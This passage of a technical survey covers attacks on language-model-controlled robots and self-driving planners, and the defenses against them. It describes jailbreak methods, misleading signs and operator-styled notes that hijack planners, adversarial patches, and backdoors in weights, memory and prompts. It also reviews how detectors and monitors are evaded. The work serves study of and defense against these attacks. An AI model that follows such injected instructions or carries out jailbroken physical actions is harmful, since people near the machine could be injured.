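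Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, automated jailbreaking with a method called RoboPAIR. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. A judge model then scores how harmful the answer is, and a checker model scores whether the robot has the functions the answer calls. The first model uses both scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds. RoboPAIR is based on PAIR, a chatbot attack that lacks the checker and often led to calls to functions that didn't exist.

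The researchers tried seven harmful tasks five times each on three systems. The table gives the number of successes out of 35.

| System | Plain request | Repeated request without the harmful details | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, an NVIDIA driving model | 5 | 35 | 9 | 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | 1 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | 3 | 34 | 17 | 35 |

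RoboPAIR was hardly necessary. After a refusal, it was usually enough to ask for the same movements without saying what they were for.

Dolphins only generated plans for recorded video clips, but the Go2, a commercial product, physically carried out the movements. The researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into anything in its path. A safeguard that the planner can switch off gives little protection against a jailbreak, and presumably no more against a backdoor.

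*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can only speak to the robot, and describes three methods. In a contextual jailbreak, the attacker asks the robot to play a villain. Safety misalignment exploits models that refuse in words but still output the harmful action. Conceptual deception rephrases the harmful act as innocent-sounding steps.

These attacks still work on a newer robot model, though not equally well. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. With driving images, conceptual deception succeeded 98% of the time and RoboPAIR 70%, but the other two BadRobot methods succeeded only 1% of the time each. Across all six image sets, the rates ranged from 29% to 99% for conceptual deception and from 17% to 81% for RoboPAIR. The model only had to answer "okay" or "deny", so the test doesn't show whether it would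 have produced a plan a robot could carry out.

POEX, a jailbreak method from 2024, was designed to produce plans that a robot can carry out. Huang and colleagues describe it as adding words to the end of a harmful command, then using a separate model that checks whether the resulting plan makes sense and is physically possible. The attack uses the results to choose better words.

### Prompt injection through signs and notes

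In *prompt injection*, the attacker puts commands into material that the model reads while it does its job. The user's request can be harmless. For a software assistant, the material might be a web page or an email. For a robot with a camera, it might also be a sign in the street.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs with misleading text to hijack AI-controlled cars and drones. A language model proposed short phrases and learned from the target model's responses which ones worked. A search then chose the phrase and colors that worked best across a set of images. The attacker needs to query the target model but doesn't need its weights. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* announced the work for a 2026 IEEE conference on secure machine learning.

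The table shows how often two unaltered models gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first two tests used images that had not been used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a driving maneuver | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Small robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
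| Small robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The success rates for InternVL greatly overstate the sign's effect, because the model often made the attacker's choice without any sign. The robot-car figures count decisions on photographs from the car's camera. In a flight simulator, where the decisions did control movement, a sign diverted the drone to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs.

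Burbano and colleagues also looked at GPT-4o's explanations. One included a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, followed by an instruction to proceed because of the sign.

Simple printed notes worked less often on robot-arm planners. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put 20 different notes on a table where an arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. When shown photographs of the table, GPT-4o chose what the note demanded 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. A friendly note with no instruction had no effect.

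Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's reasoning included a reference to the note, so an investigator with the log would find the cause quickly.

None of these models is current, but newer ones are also vulnerable. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) hid commands in images to make models call a tool. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test did not involve robots.

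### Adversarial patches

An *adversarial patch* is a pattern that an attacker computes to exploit errors in how an untampered model processes images. It contains no human-readable command.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, made patches that cause vision-language-action models to mislocate the robot's arm. They adjusted each patch to suppress the model's internal features for the real arm and make its features for the patch resemble those of an arm. The model then plans movements from the wrong starting point.

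In a simulator, the patch covered 5% of the image. The OpenVLA model used to design it failed every task with the patch and 16% of tasks without it. Eleven other models failed an average of 61.6% of tasks with the patch and about 13% without it. The four CronusVLA models among them were much more resistant, failing an average of 21% of tasks with the patch and 8% without it.

This attack looks much like BadVLA's backdoor, which also makes a robot fail when a small block of pixels appears. But Fu and colleagues' patch works on a clean model, whereas BadVLA's block has little effect unless the model has been tampered with. The patch also only makes the robot fail, while an attacker who trains a backdoor can choose a specific action for the robot to take.

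### Three questions that separate them

The harmful output alone doesn't reveal which kind of attack caused it. Zhang and colleagues define a jailbreak in BadRobot by the result. For an input i, let S_L(i) be 1 if the robot's words are safe and 0 if they are not, and let S_A(i) be the same for its actions. The system is jailbroken if a malicious input i′ exists for which

S_L(i′) · S_A(i′) = 0.

By this formula, a kitchen robot that cuts a hand after hearing a trigger word is also jailbroken, because the definition doesn't ask whether anyone altered the model. Three questions help to tell the attacks apart:

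1. Did the attacker alter some part of the system before the harmful input arrived?
2. Does the same input work on an unaltered copy?
3. What must the owner replace to remove the fault?

The second question has two versions, because "copy" can mean the whole system or only the language model. In the model-only version, the clean model receives the complete prompt, including any text the attacker planted. The table gives the answers that follow from how each attack works.

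| Attack | Part altered beforehand | Works on a clean copy of the whole system? | Works on a clean model with the same full prompt? | What to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | None | Yes | Yes | Nothing planted; the model or its safeguards need improving |
| Misleading sign | None in the robot | Yes | Yes | The sign, though the weakness remains |
| Adversarial patch | None in the robot | Yes | Yes | The patch, though the weakness remains |
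| Backdoor in the weights | Model or adapter | No | No | The weights |
| Poisoned in-context examples | Examples and a hidden function | No | Yes, it writes the malicious call | The examples and the function |
| Poisoned memory, untouched weights | Stored entries | No | Yes | The entries |
| Misleading function description | Function library | No | Yes, it calls the false tool | The library entry |
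| Rule hidden in the robot's instructions | System prompt | No | Yes | The system prompt |

The last four rows are hard to classify. To the owner, each is a planted fault, since a robot straight from an honest supplier would not behave this way. But the language model is unaltered, and any similar model would probably respond to the planted text in much the same way.

The questions can identify a planted fault, but the fault is a backdoor only if it also has a trigger. FuncPoison's misleading function description had no trigger in the tests, so it is better classified as prompt injection through stored text.

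A sequence of three movements triggers the rule that Obidov and colleagues hid in a robot's instructions. The rule fits the usual idea of prompt injection poorly, because it comes from the supplier rather than from a stranger's text, and it sits where a supplier's instructions belong. The model obeyed it and the customer is the one deceived, so "backdoor in the product" seems more accurate.

### The dispute over the word "backdoor"

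Al Nahian and colleagues distinguish their attack, MuTRAP, from attacks that use poisoned examples in the prompt. They argue that such examples make no lasting change to the model's parameters, so a defender can easily stop the attack by changing or filtering the context. A traditional backdoor stays in the parameters whatever the prompt contains.

Liu and colleagues call their attack a contextual backdoor even though it works through poisoned examples, and Chen and colleagues call AgentPoison a backdoor attack even though it changes only stored entries. Both groups define a backdoor by the fact that the system works normally until a trigger appears. Huang and colleagues' survey uses a similar definition, based on a system's behavior rather than its weights. It classifies the contextual attack as a backdoor, though it also calls that attack route "prompt injection".

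The narrower definition is useful in practice because it identifies faults that survive a change of prompt and that nobody can find by reading text. It also keeps "backdoor" from covering every conditional malicious instruction. However, an attack placed in text is "easily mitigated" only if the owner knows which text to replace, and AgentPoison's planted entries are hard to tell from genuine records.

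MuTRAP itself is hard to classify under the narrower definition. Its backdoor is in the soft prompt, not in the server's model, so replacing the soft prompt removes it, much as replacing the poisoned examples removes the contextual attack. The main difference is that a text filter can't inspect a soft prompt. Al Nahian and colleagues don't apply the distinction strictly, since their comparison table lists the contextual attack as a backdoor.

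The broader definition is more useful for robots, because people are harmed by what the whole machine does, and a hidden rule in its memory can be as dangerous as one in its weights. But anyone reporting a backdoor should also state where the rule is stored. Otherwise, the owner of a robot with a backdoor in its retrieval memory might replace the model at great expense without removing the backdoor.

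### Why the label matters

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and prompt filters check for such requests before they reach the model. A jailbreak still contains a harmful request for both to detect, although it is disguised. Yeke and colleagues found that, without any attack, five models refused 88% to 98% of openly harmful goals and accepted 95% to 99% of harmless ones.

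An instruction that triggers a backdoor can look harmless, such as "serve apple" with a made-up word added. When a football triggers a driving model's backdoor, the prompt may contain no unusual text. The target behavior may not look forbidden either, since cars routinely accelerate. Better refusal training would therefore do little to stop such an attack.

Defenses against text in the scene also work only against certain attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues reduced the success rate of their notes to zero by masking all text in the image, but a robot that has to read medicine labels couldn't use this method. Masking would also hide a backdoor trigger word printed on a wall, but not a trigger object such as a balloon or a traffic cone.

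Even among jailbreaks, a defense that stops one method may not stop another. Yeke and colleagues tested RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan against safety rules for its surroundings. On one dataset, it cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%, but conceptual deception still succeeded 94% of the time. They report that RoboGuard sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" when it translated an instruction into a plan, which removed the sign of danger. A prompt that told the model to avoid harm helped on most datasets, but on the driving images RoboPAIR's success rate rose from 70% to 82%.

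An advantage of checking the plan instead of the request is that the cause of a dangerous step doesn't matter. For future work, Al Nahian and colleagues list RoboGuard among possible defenses against their own backdoor. They also mention a check from BadRobot that compares the robot's words with its actions. That check suits models that refuse a request aloud but carry it out anyway. It would probably miss BALD's backdoor, because the model's false reasoning agrees with its action.

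The label also affects what to do after an incident. An investigator can replay the recorded input on a clean copy of the same model, and if the copy misbehaves too, the weights are probably not the cause. The test is less informative with a different model. One of Samarakoon and colleagues' notes worked every time on Gemini with two of the three user commands but never on GPT-4o or Qwen, although nobody had tampered with any of them. So if another model isn't affected by the input, that doesn't prove the first one has a backdoor. This is a problem for someone who downloaded a poisoned checkpoint and has no clean version to compare it with.

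### Attacks that combine two kinds

A backdoor can enable a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues planted one that switches off refusals, so anyone who knows the trigger can make a harmful request without disguising it. On a robot, this would let the attacker choose among harmful acts instead of being limited to one fixed in training. A filter on requests could help here because the harmful request appears in plain words, but the filter would have to run outside the poisoned model.

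Prompt injection can also plant a backdoor. In MINJA, which attacks an agent's memory through ordinary queries, the attacker's text is a prompt injection when the agent first reads it. Once the agent has stored the text as a record, a later query from an innocent user can activate it. Cleanup would require deleting the record and closing the route by which it got in.

CHAI's signs combine prompt injection with some properties of an adversarial patch. The words matter most, but the colors can determine whether the attack works. On the images used to design the landing attack, GPT-4o followed the sign 72.8% of the time with optimized colors and 25.5% with plain ones. A person would read the same command in both versions, so part of the effect must come from how the model processes the image. A filter that recognizes suspicious commands might stop both signs, while training the model to handle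 unusual colors would address only the part of the effect that comes from color.

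## Detecting and removing backdoors in planners

A defender usually has to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or whether the planner has a backdoor at all. The options depend on which parts of the system the defender can access. A company that rents a planner through a public interface can only change the input text and check the output. A company that has downloaded the weights can also retrain the model or monitor its internal activity.

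The researchers who designed BALD, the contextual backdoor and BadVLMDriver also ran the defense tests on them. They mostly tried existing defenses, so a determined defender might do better. But a real attacker might adapt the attack to evade each defense, which the researchers didn't try.

### Removing odd words from the prompt

A filter called ONION deletes words that don't seem to belong in a prompt. A small language model first calculates the perplexity of the whole text, p₀, and then the perplexity pᵢ of the text without word i. The word's suspicion score is

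fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A word's score is high if the text reads much more naturally without it. The filter removes the k highest-scoring words and sends the rest to the planner.

Jiao and colleagues ran ONION on backdoored planners in the city scenes, with these results:

| Words removed | Word attack success | Clean performance, word attack | Scene attack success | Clean performance, scene attack | Running time |
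|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 1× |
| 1 | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 7.9× |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 80% | 64% | 8.0× |
| 10 | 24% | 64% | 76% | 60% | 7.7× |

Removing one word did nothing, probably because the trigger is a phrase of several words and a long scene description contains other words with high scores. Removing ten words stopped most of the word attacks, but the planner then chose the wrong maneuver in five more of the 50 ordinary scenes. A filter that deletes ten words may well delete one that matters, such as the color of a traffic light.

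The eightfold running time is a serious problem for a moving car. It hardly depends on k, because the filter has to score every word no matter how many it removes. But the filter could score the words in parallel, which might reduce the delay considerably.

The ONION filter had almost no effect on the scene attack, which uses no odd words. It flagged only 2 of 20 prompts poisoned with the contextual backdoor, probably because the trigger words were common color names.

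A language model can check a whole instruction for triggers instead of scoring single words. *AttackVLA* used DeepSeek-Chat for this and lowered the average success rate of the BackdoorVLA attack on OpenVLA from about 75% to 55%. BackdoorVLA's trigger combines an odd word with a visible object. Randomly changing the instruction had no effect, nor did adding noise to the camera image.

### Adding clean examples

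If a retrieved or in-context example is poisoned, a defender can try to counteract it by adding clean examples to the prompt. Jiao and colleagues tested this against BALD's knowledge injection attack, with one poisoned entry in the prompt. PaLM2 mostly returned to correct decisions after they added two clean examples, but GPT-3.5 still followed the backdoor almost every time after they added ten.

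Clean examples are a weak remedy here because they leave the trigger phrase in the prompt and the rule in the weights. Running the word filter on the memory itself would make more sense, because the planted entry contains an odd phrase and the owner could clean the memory before the car drives, when an eightfold delay doesn't matter. Jiao and colleagues don't report testing this.

For the contextual backdoor, Liu and colleagues placed one to eight clean examples between the supplier's examples and the user's instruction. Attack success fell from 95.2% to 80.6% as the number of clean examples rose. They stopped at eight because the model limited prompt length. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a user could now add many more.

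Liu and colleagues also used a retriever to pick the most relevant examples from the supplier's pool. Of the examples it chose, 42% were poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time. They normally poisoned half of the examples, so the retriever did little better than random choice. A retriever selects examples by their similarity to the instruction, and a poisoned example can be as similar as a clean one.

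A user who can write eight good examples might as well use them instead of the supplier's, but users may not know that the supplier's examples exist.

### Reviewing the generated code

When a planner writes code, people and software can inspect that code before the robot runs it. Liu and colleagues tried PBDT, a scanner for backdoors in Python code, on 20 backdoored programs, and it flagged one. They then asked five Python developers with three to five years of experience to review 20 programs. None found anything suspicious while the malicious function was hidden.

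With all the code visible, they flagged 65%, and a check took 15.4 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues consider full access often impractical. But the malicious code is in one function that many programs call, so a robot's owner would have to review it only once, when the supplier installs it, no matter how many programs the planner writes afterward. A rule against installing functions without readable source code would therefore be a better defense than the 65% suggests.

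The test included only backdoored programs, so it did not measure the false alarm rate. The developers could see all the code but still missed the backdoor in about a third of the programs. A more careful attacker could hide the check for the trigger object better.

### Stopping dangerous behavior

A monitor can also check how the machine moves instead of checking the program. Liu and colleagues put one on their small Jetbot car. It calculates a driving risk score using a neural network and Gaussian processes (a statistical method). If the score exceeds 50, the car stops immediately and drops its remaining commands. In 20 test cases, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 25%, while performance in normal driving fell by 10 percentage points. That is 14 fewer successful attacks and, if the normal driving tests also had 20 runs, about two more failures. The sample is small, but the drop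 in successful attacks is too large to be chance.

Such a monitor doesn't depend on the trigger or on how the hidden rule got in, so it should work about as well against a poisoned checkpoint as against poisoned examples. However, it detects only the kind of harm it was built for. It would miss the version of the attack that uploads pictures of people's faces, and an attacker who wants a car to stop on a highway could use the monitor to stop it. Liu and colleagues also point out that an attacker might tamper with the monitor itself.

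Huang and colleagues describe stricter checks on plans and movements. In reachability analysis, software calculates every position a vehicle could reach after an action and allows the action only if all of them are safe. Other systems write safety rules as logical formulas and repair any plan that breaks one. According to the survey, one such guardrail, RoboGuard, cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%, but it did much worse against jailbreaks in tests by Yeke and colleagues.

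These checks can stop a backdoored planner from hitting a wall more easily than from leaving a knife on a bed, because the geometry of a collision is the same everywhere, while somebody has to think of a rule about knives and beds. For planners that receive a clear instruction, a second model that compares the planner's command with that instruction helps catch harmful actions that no rule covers, although it missed about a quarter of the successful attacks in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's test.

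### Retraining the planner

All of the defenses so far leave a backdoor in the weights untouched. To remove it, the defender has to change the weights. Jiao and colleagues tried three kinds of training against BALD's word attack, using only the highway scenes:

- **Random words.** They added random words to the training samples and rewrote some sentences while the model learned the backdoor. This simulates a developer whose dataset an attacker has poisoned. The attack still succeeded every time.
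- **Clean retraining.** They trained the finished model further on a small clean dataset, which lowered the attack's success rate to 58%.
- **Training on the known trigger.** They gave the model inputs that contained the trigger phrase, paired with correct reasoning. Attack success fell to 0%.

The third method is highly effective, but a defender who knows the trigger could simply filter it out of the prompt. Retraining is the better remedy because it might also work against slightly different wordings of the trigger.

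Clean retraining worked better against BadVLMDriver's football backdoor than against BALD. Retraining on 3,000 clean images almost eliminated the football backdoor, while smaller sets, starting at 600 images, generally removed less of it. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference from BALD, although the models and triggers also differed.

### Is the cost of retraining a real obstacle?

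The BadVLMDriver paper argues that this defense takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean VLM and is therefore infeasible for carmakers that rely on other companies' models. Huang and colleagues similarly describe backdoors in the weights as hard to remove without costly retraining.

Carmakers seem to need few extra resources to fine-tune a planner on clean data. *AgentRAE* (2026), which plants backdoors in agents that operate phones, estimates that one fine-tuning pass on a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model takes about two GPU-hours. Carmakers already fine-tune their planners on their own driving data, and 3,000 images is a very small dataset by their standards. They also need a correct answer for each image. BadVLMDriver's clean answers came from the model without the backdoor. A victim may not have that model, but another VLM or human labelers could write the answers.

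A customer can't retrain the planner if their only access is through an interface that doesn't offer fine-tuning, or if their license forbids it. A small robotics company may also lack good data for retraining.

More seriously, the defender can't tell whether the retraining worked. In the highway tests, the model chose the right lane in 100% of ordinary scenes before and after every treatment, whether the attack succeeded 100%, 58% or 0% of the time. The difference appears only in tests that include the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Some backdoors also survive retraining much better than these two did. In *AgentRAE*, the attack still succeeded 86.42% of the time after fine-tuning, and INFUSE, the attack on robot models, was designed to survive a customer's ordinary training.

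MuTRAP hides its backdoor in a soft prompt. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that cutting out suspicious parts of the network might ruin this prompt, because it has only a few hundred thousand parameters. The owner could instead train a new soft prompt, which requires trustworthy data but little compute, since a single GPU was enough for each of their language-model experiments.

### Recovering the target or the trigger

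Removing a backdoor is much easier when the trigger is known, so several methods try to extract the trigger or the target behavior from the model itself. Al Nahian and colleagues discuss two of these methods.

BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), tries to recover the target behavior. According to Al Nahian and colleagues, it relies on the unusually strong link that poisoned training creates between certain tokens and one fixed malicious output. If a scan of a kitchen robot's planner found a plan for cutting a hand, the owner could reject the model without knowing the trigger.

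*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), tries to recover the trigger. It first extracts patterns the model memorized from poisoned training samples, then adjusts candidate token sequences until one reproduces the abnormal behavior.

Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using many triggers makes both methods less effective. With one trigger, all the poisoned samples strengthen the same link, which makes it stand out. With ten or twenty, fewer samples strengthen each link, so it is harder to distinguish from the model's ordinary associations.

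The argument is plausible for recovering triggers but less so for recovering targets. In most of MuTRAP's experiments, every trigger leads to the same plan for cutting a hand, so adding triggers doesn't vary the target. A defender who is only deciding whether to use a model also needs to find only one of the twenty triggers. Having many triggers is a bigger problem for someone who wants to repair the model, because training it to ignore one phrase might leave the other nineteen working.

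Al Nahian and colleagues didn't run either scanner on their planners, so their argument is untested. The defense tests for BALD, the contextual backdoor and BadVLMDriver don't include the scanners either. Driving planners might be harder to scan than household ones because the target behavior can be a single ordinary word such as "accelerate". A clean planner also produces that word often, so recovering it would be little evidence of a backdoor.

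Scanning can also take a lot of computation. *AgentRAE* calls one older method, MNTD, impractical for large multimodal models because it requires training thousands of additional models for comparison. At two GPU-hours each, training a thousand models would take about ten days on eight GPUs. This is too much for a hobbyist, but a carmaker about to put a planner into a million cars could easily do it.

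### Defenses built for robot models

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a defense designed for vision-language-action models. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks for signs of a backdoor while the robot operates. It needs access to the model's internal activity and a small set of normal runs, but no examples of the trigger.

**Raising an alarm.** The model divides each camera image into small patches and processes them in many layers. At each layer, TrustVLA converts the internal state of a patch into a score zₖ for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary. It treats exp(zₖ) as evidence for token k and calculates an uncertainty

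U = V / (Σ exp(zₖ) + 2V),

which falls as the total evidence grows. In a normal scene, U varies from patch to patch. When Fu and colleagues triggered the BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors, U became almost uniform across the image in the later layers, while the earliest layer varied more than usual. TrustVLA combines these signs with a measure of how quickly evidence builds up, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold R* set from normal runs.

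To find the trigger, TrustVLA then lists small groups of patches that get more of the model's attention in the later layers than they do overall. It hides each group in turn and recalculates the total. If hiding a group of at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image, brings the total back below R*, it treats that group as the trigger.

Software paints over the group to match its surroundings, and the robot acts on the repaired image. If no group passes the test, the system switches to a fail-safe mode.

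Fu and colleagues measured attack success as the fraction by which the trigger lowers the robot's task success rate, (s − s′)/s, where s is the success rate without the trigger and s′ is the rate with it. The table gives averages for OpenVLA over the four LIBERO suites.

| Defense | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Compressing the image | 100% | 100% |
| Adding noise to the image | 100% | 100% |
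| Auditing and resetting some of the weights | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

The alarm went off in 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs and in none of 4,000 normal ones. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from finding or painting over the trigger. The lack of false alarms is impressive, but the scenes were simulated and vary less than a real kitchen does over a day. The defense also worked on π0.5 in simulation, but less consistently, and between 0.4% and 24% of normal success was still lost.

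On a real robot arm with a purple block as the trigger, a backdoored π0.5 model put strawberries in a bowl in 17 of 30 runs without the block and 1 of 30 with it. With the TrustVLA defense on, it succeeded in 15 of 30 runs with the block. In a task with blocks and a plate, the model succeeded in 28 runs without the trigger, 1 with it, and 24 with both the trigger and TrustVLA. These are good results for a physical test, but Fu and colleagues report no runs on the real arm with the defense on and the trigger absent, so the false alarm rate outside the simulator is unknown.

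TrustVLA works only if the trigger is a small, visible part of the image that the robot doesn't need for its task. It can't paint over a spoken word or the arm's starting pose. If the trigger is a knife and the task is to slice bread, removing the knife from the image makes the task impossible.

Using the method in cars would be risky for a related reason. A gray bin in the road is a trigger in BALD's scene attack, but it is also a real obstacle. If the method removed the bin from the camera image, the car might drive into it even if the backdoor was not activated. It would be safer to use only the method's alarm and hand control to a separate system that still receives the original image.

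Two other defenses target robot models. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) aims to erase backdoors by reconstructing visual tokens, the units into which a model divides an image. *TMT* (2026) is a detector that runs during use and is meant to work on tasks it has not seen before. In its real-robot demonstration of the GoBA attack, an arm told to put a carrot in a pot instead picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace when an eggplant is in view.

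Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Syeda and Elmahallawy used a backdoor that requires several conditions at once, which reduced the detection rate of Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, from 96–98% to 1–18%. TrustVLA has not been tested against an attack designed to evade it, and Fu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their claims.

### Access, results and costs

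| Defense | Access needed | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter, ten words removed | Prompt | BALD word attack: 100% → 24%; scene attack: 78% → 76% | 4–10 points of clean performance; nearly 8 times the running time |
| Word filter | Prompt | Contextual backdoor: flagged 2 of 20 prompts | Extra computation for every prompt |
| Language model that judges instructions | Prompt | BackdoorVLA: about 75% → 55% | An extra model call |
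| Clean examples | Prompt | Contextual backdoor: 95% → 81%; BALD knowledge injection: worked on PaLM2, failed on GPT-3.5 | Longer prompts |
| Code scanner | Generated program | Contextual backdoor: flagged 1 of 20 programs | Little |
| Code review | Generated program, with or without the functions it calls | Contextual backdoor: none found with the function hidden, 65% with all code visible | About 15 minutes per check with all code visible |
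| Driving-risk monitor | Sensor data and control of the brakes | Contextual backdoor on a small car: 95% → 25% | 10 points of clean performance |
| Clean retraining | Weights or a fine-tuning service | BALD word attack: 100% → 58%; BadVLMDriver: close to 0% | Clean data (3,000 images for BadVLMDriver); no way to confirm removal without the trigger |
| Training on the known trigger | Weights or a fine-tuning service, and the trigger | BALD word attack: 100% → 0% | Finding the trigger first |
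| Recovering the target or trigger | The model | Not tested on BALD, MuTRAP or BadVLMDriver | A search for each model |
| TrustVLA | Weights and internal activity | BadVLA: 100% → 7%; INFUSE: 100% → 2% (simulation) | Normal runs for calibration; constant monitoring, plus a search after each alarm |
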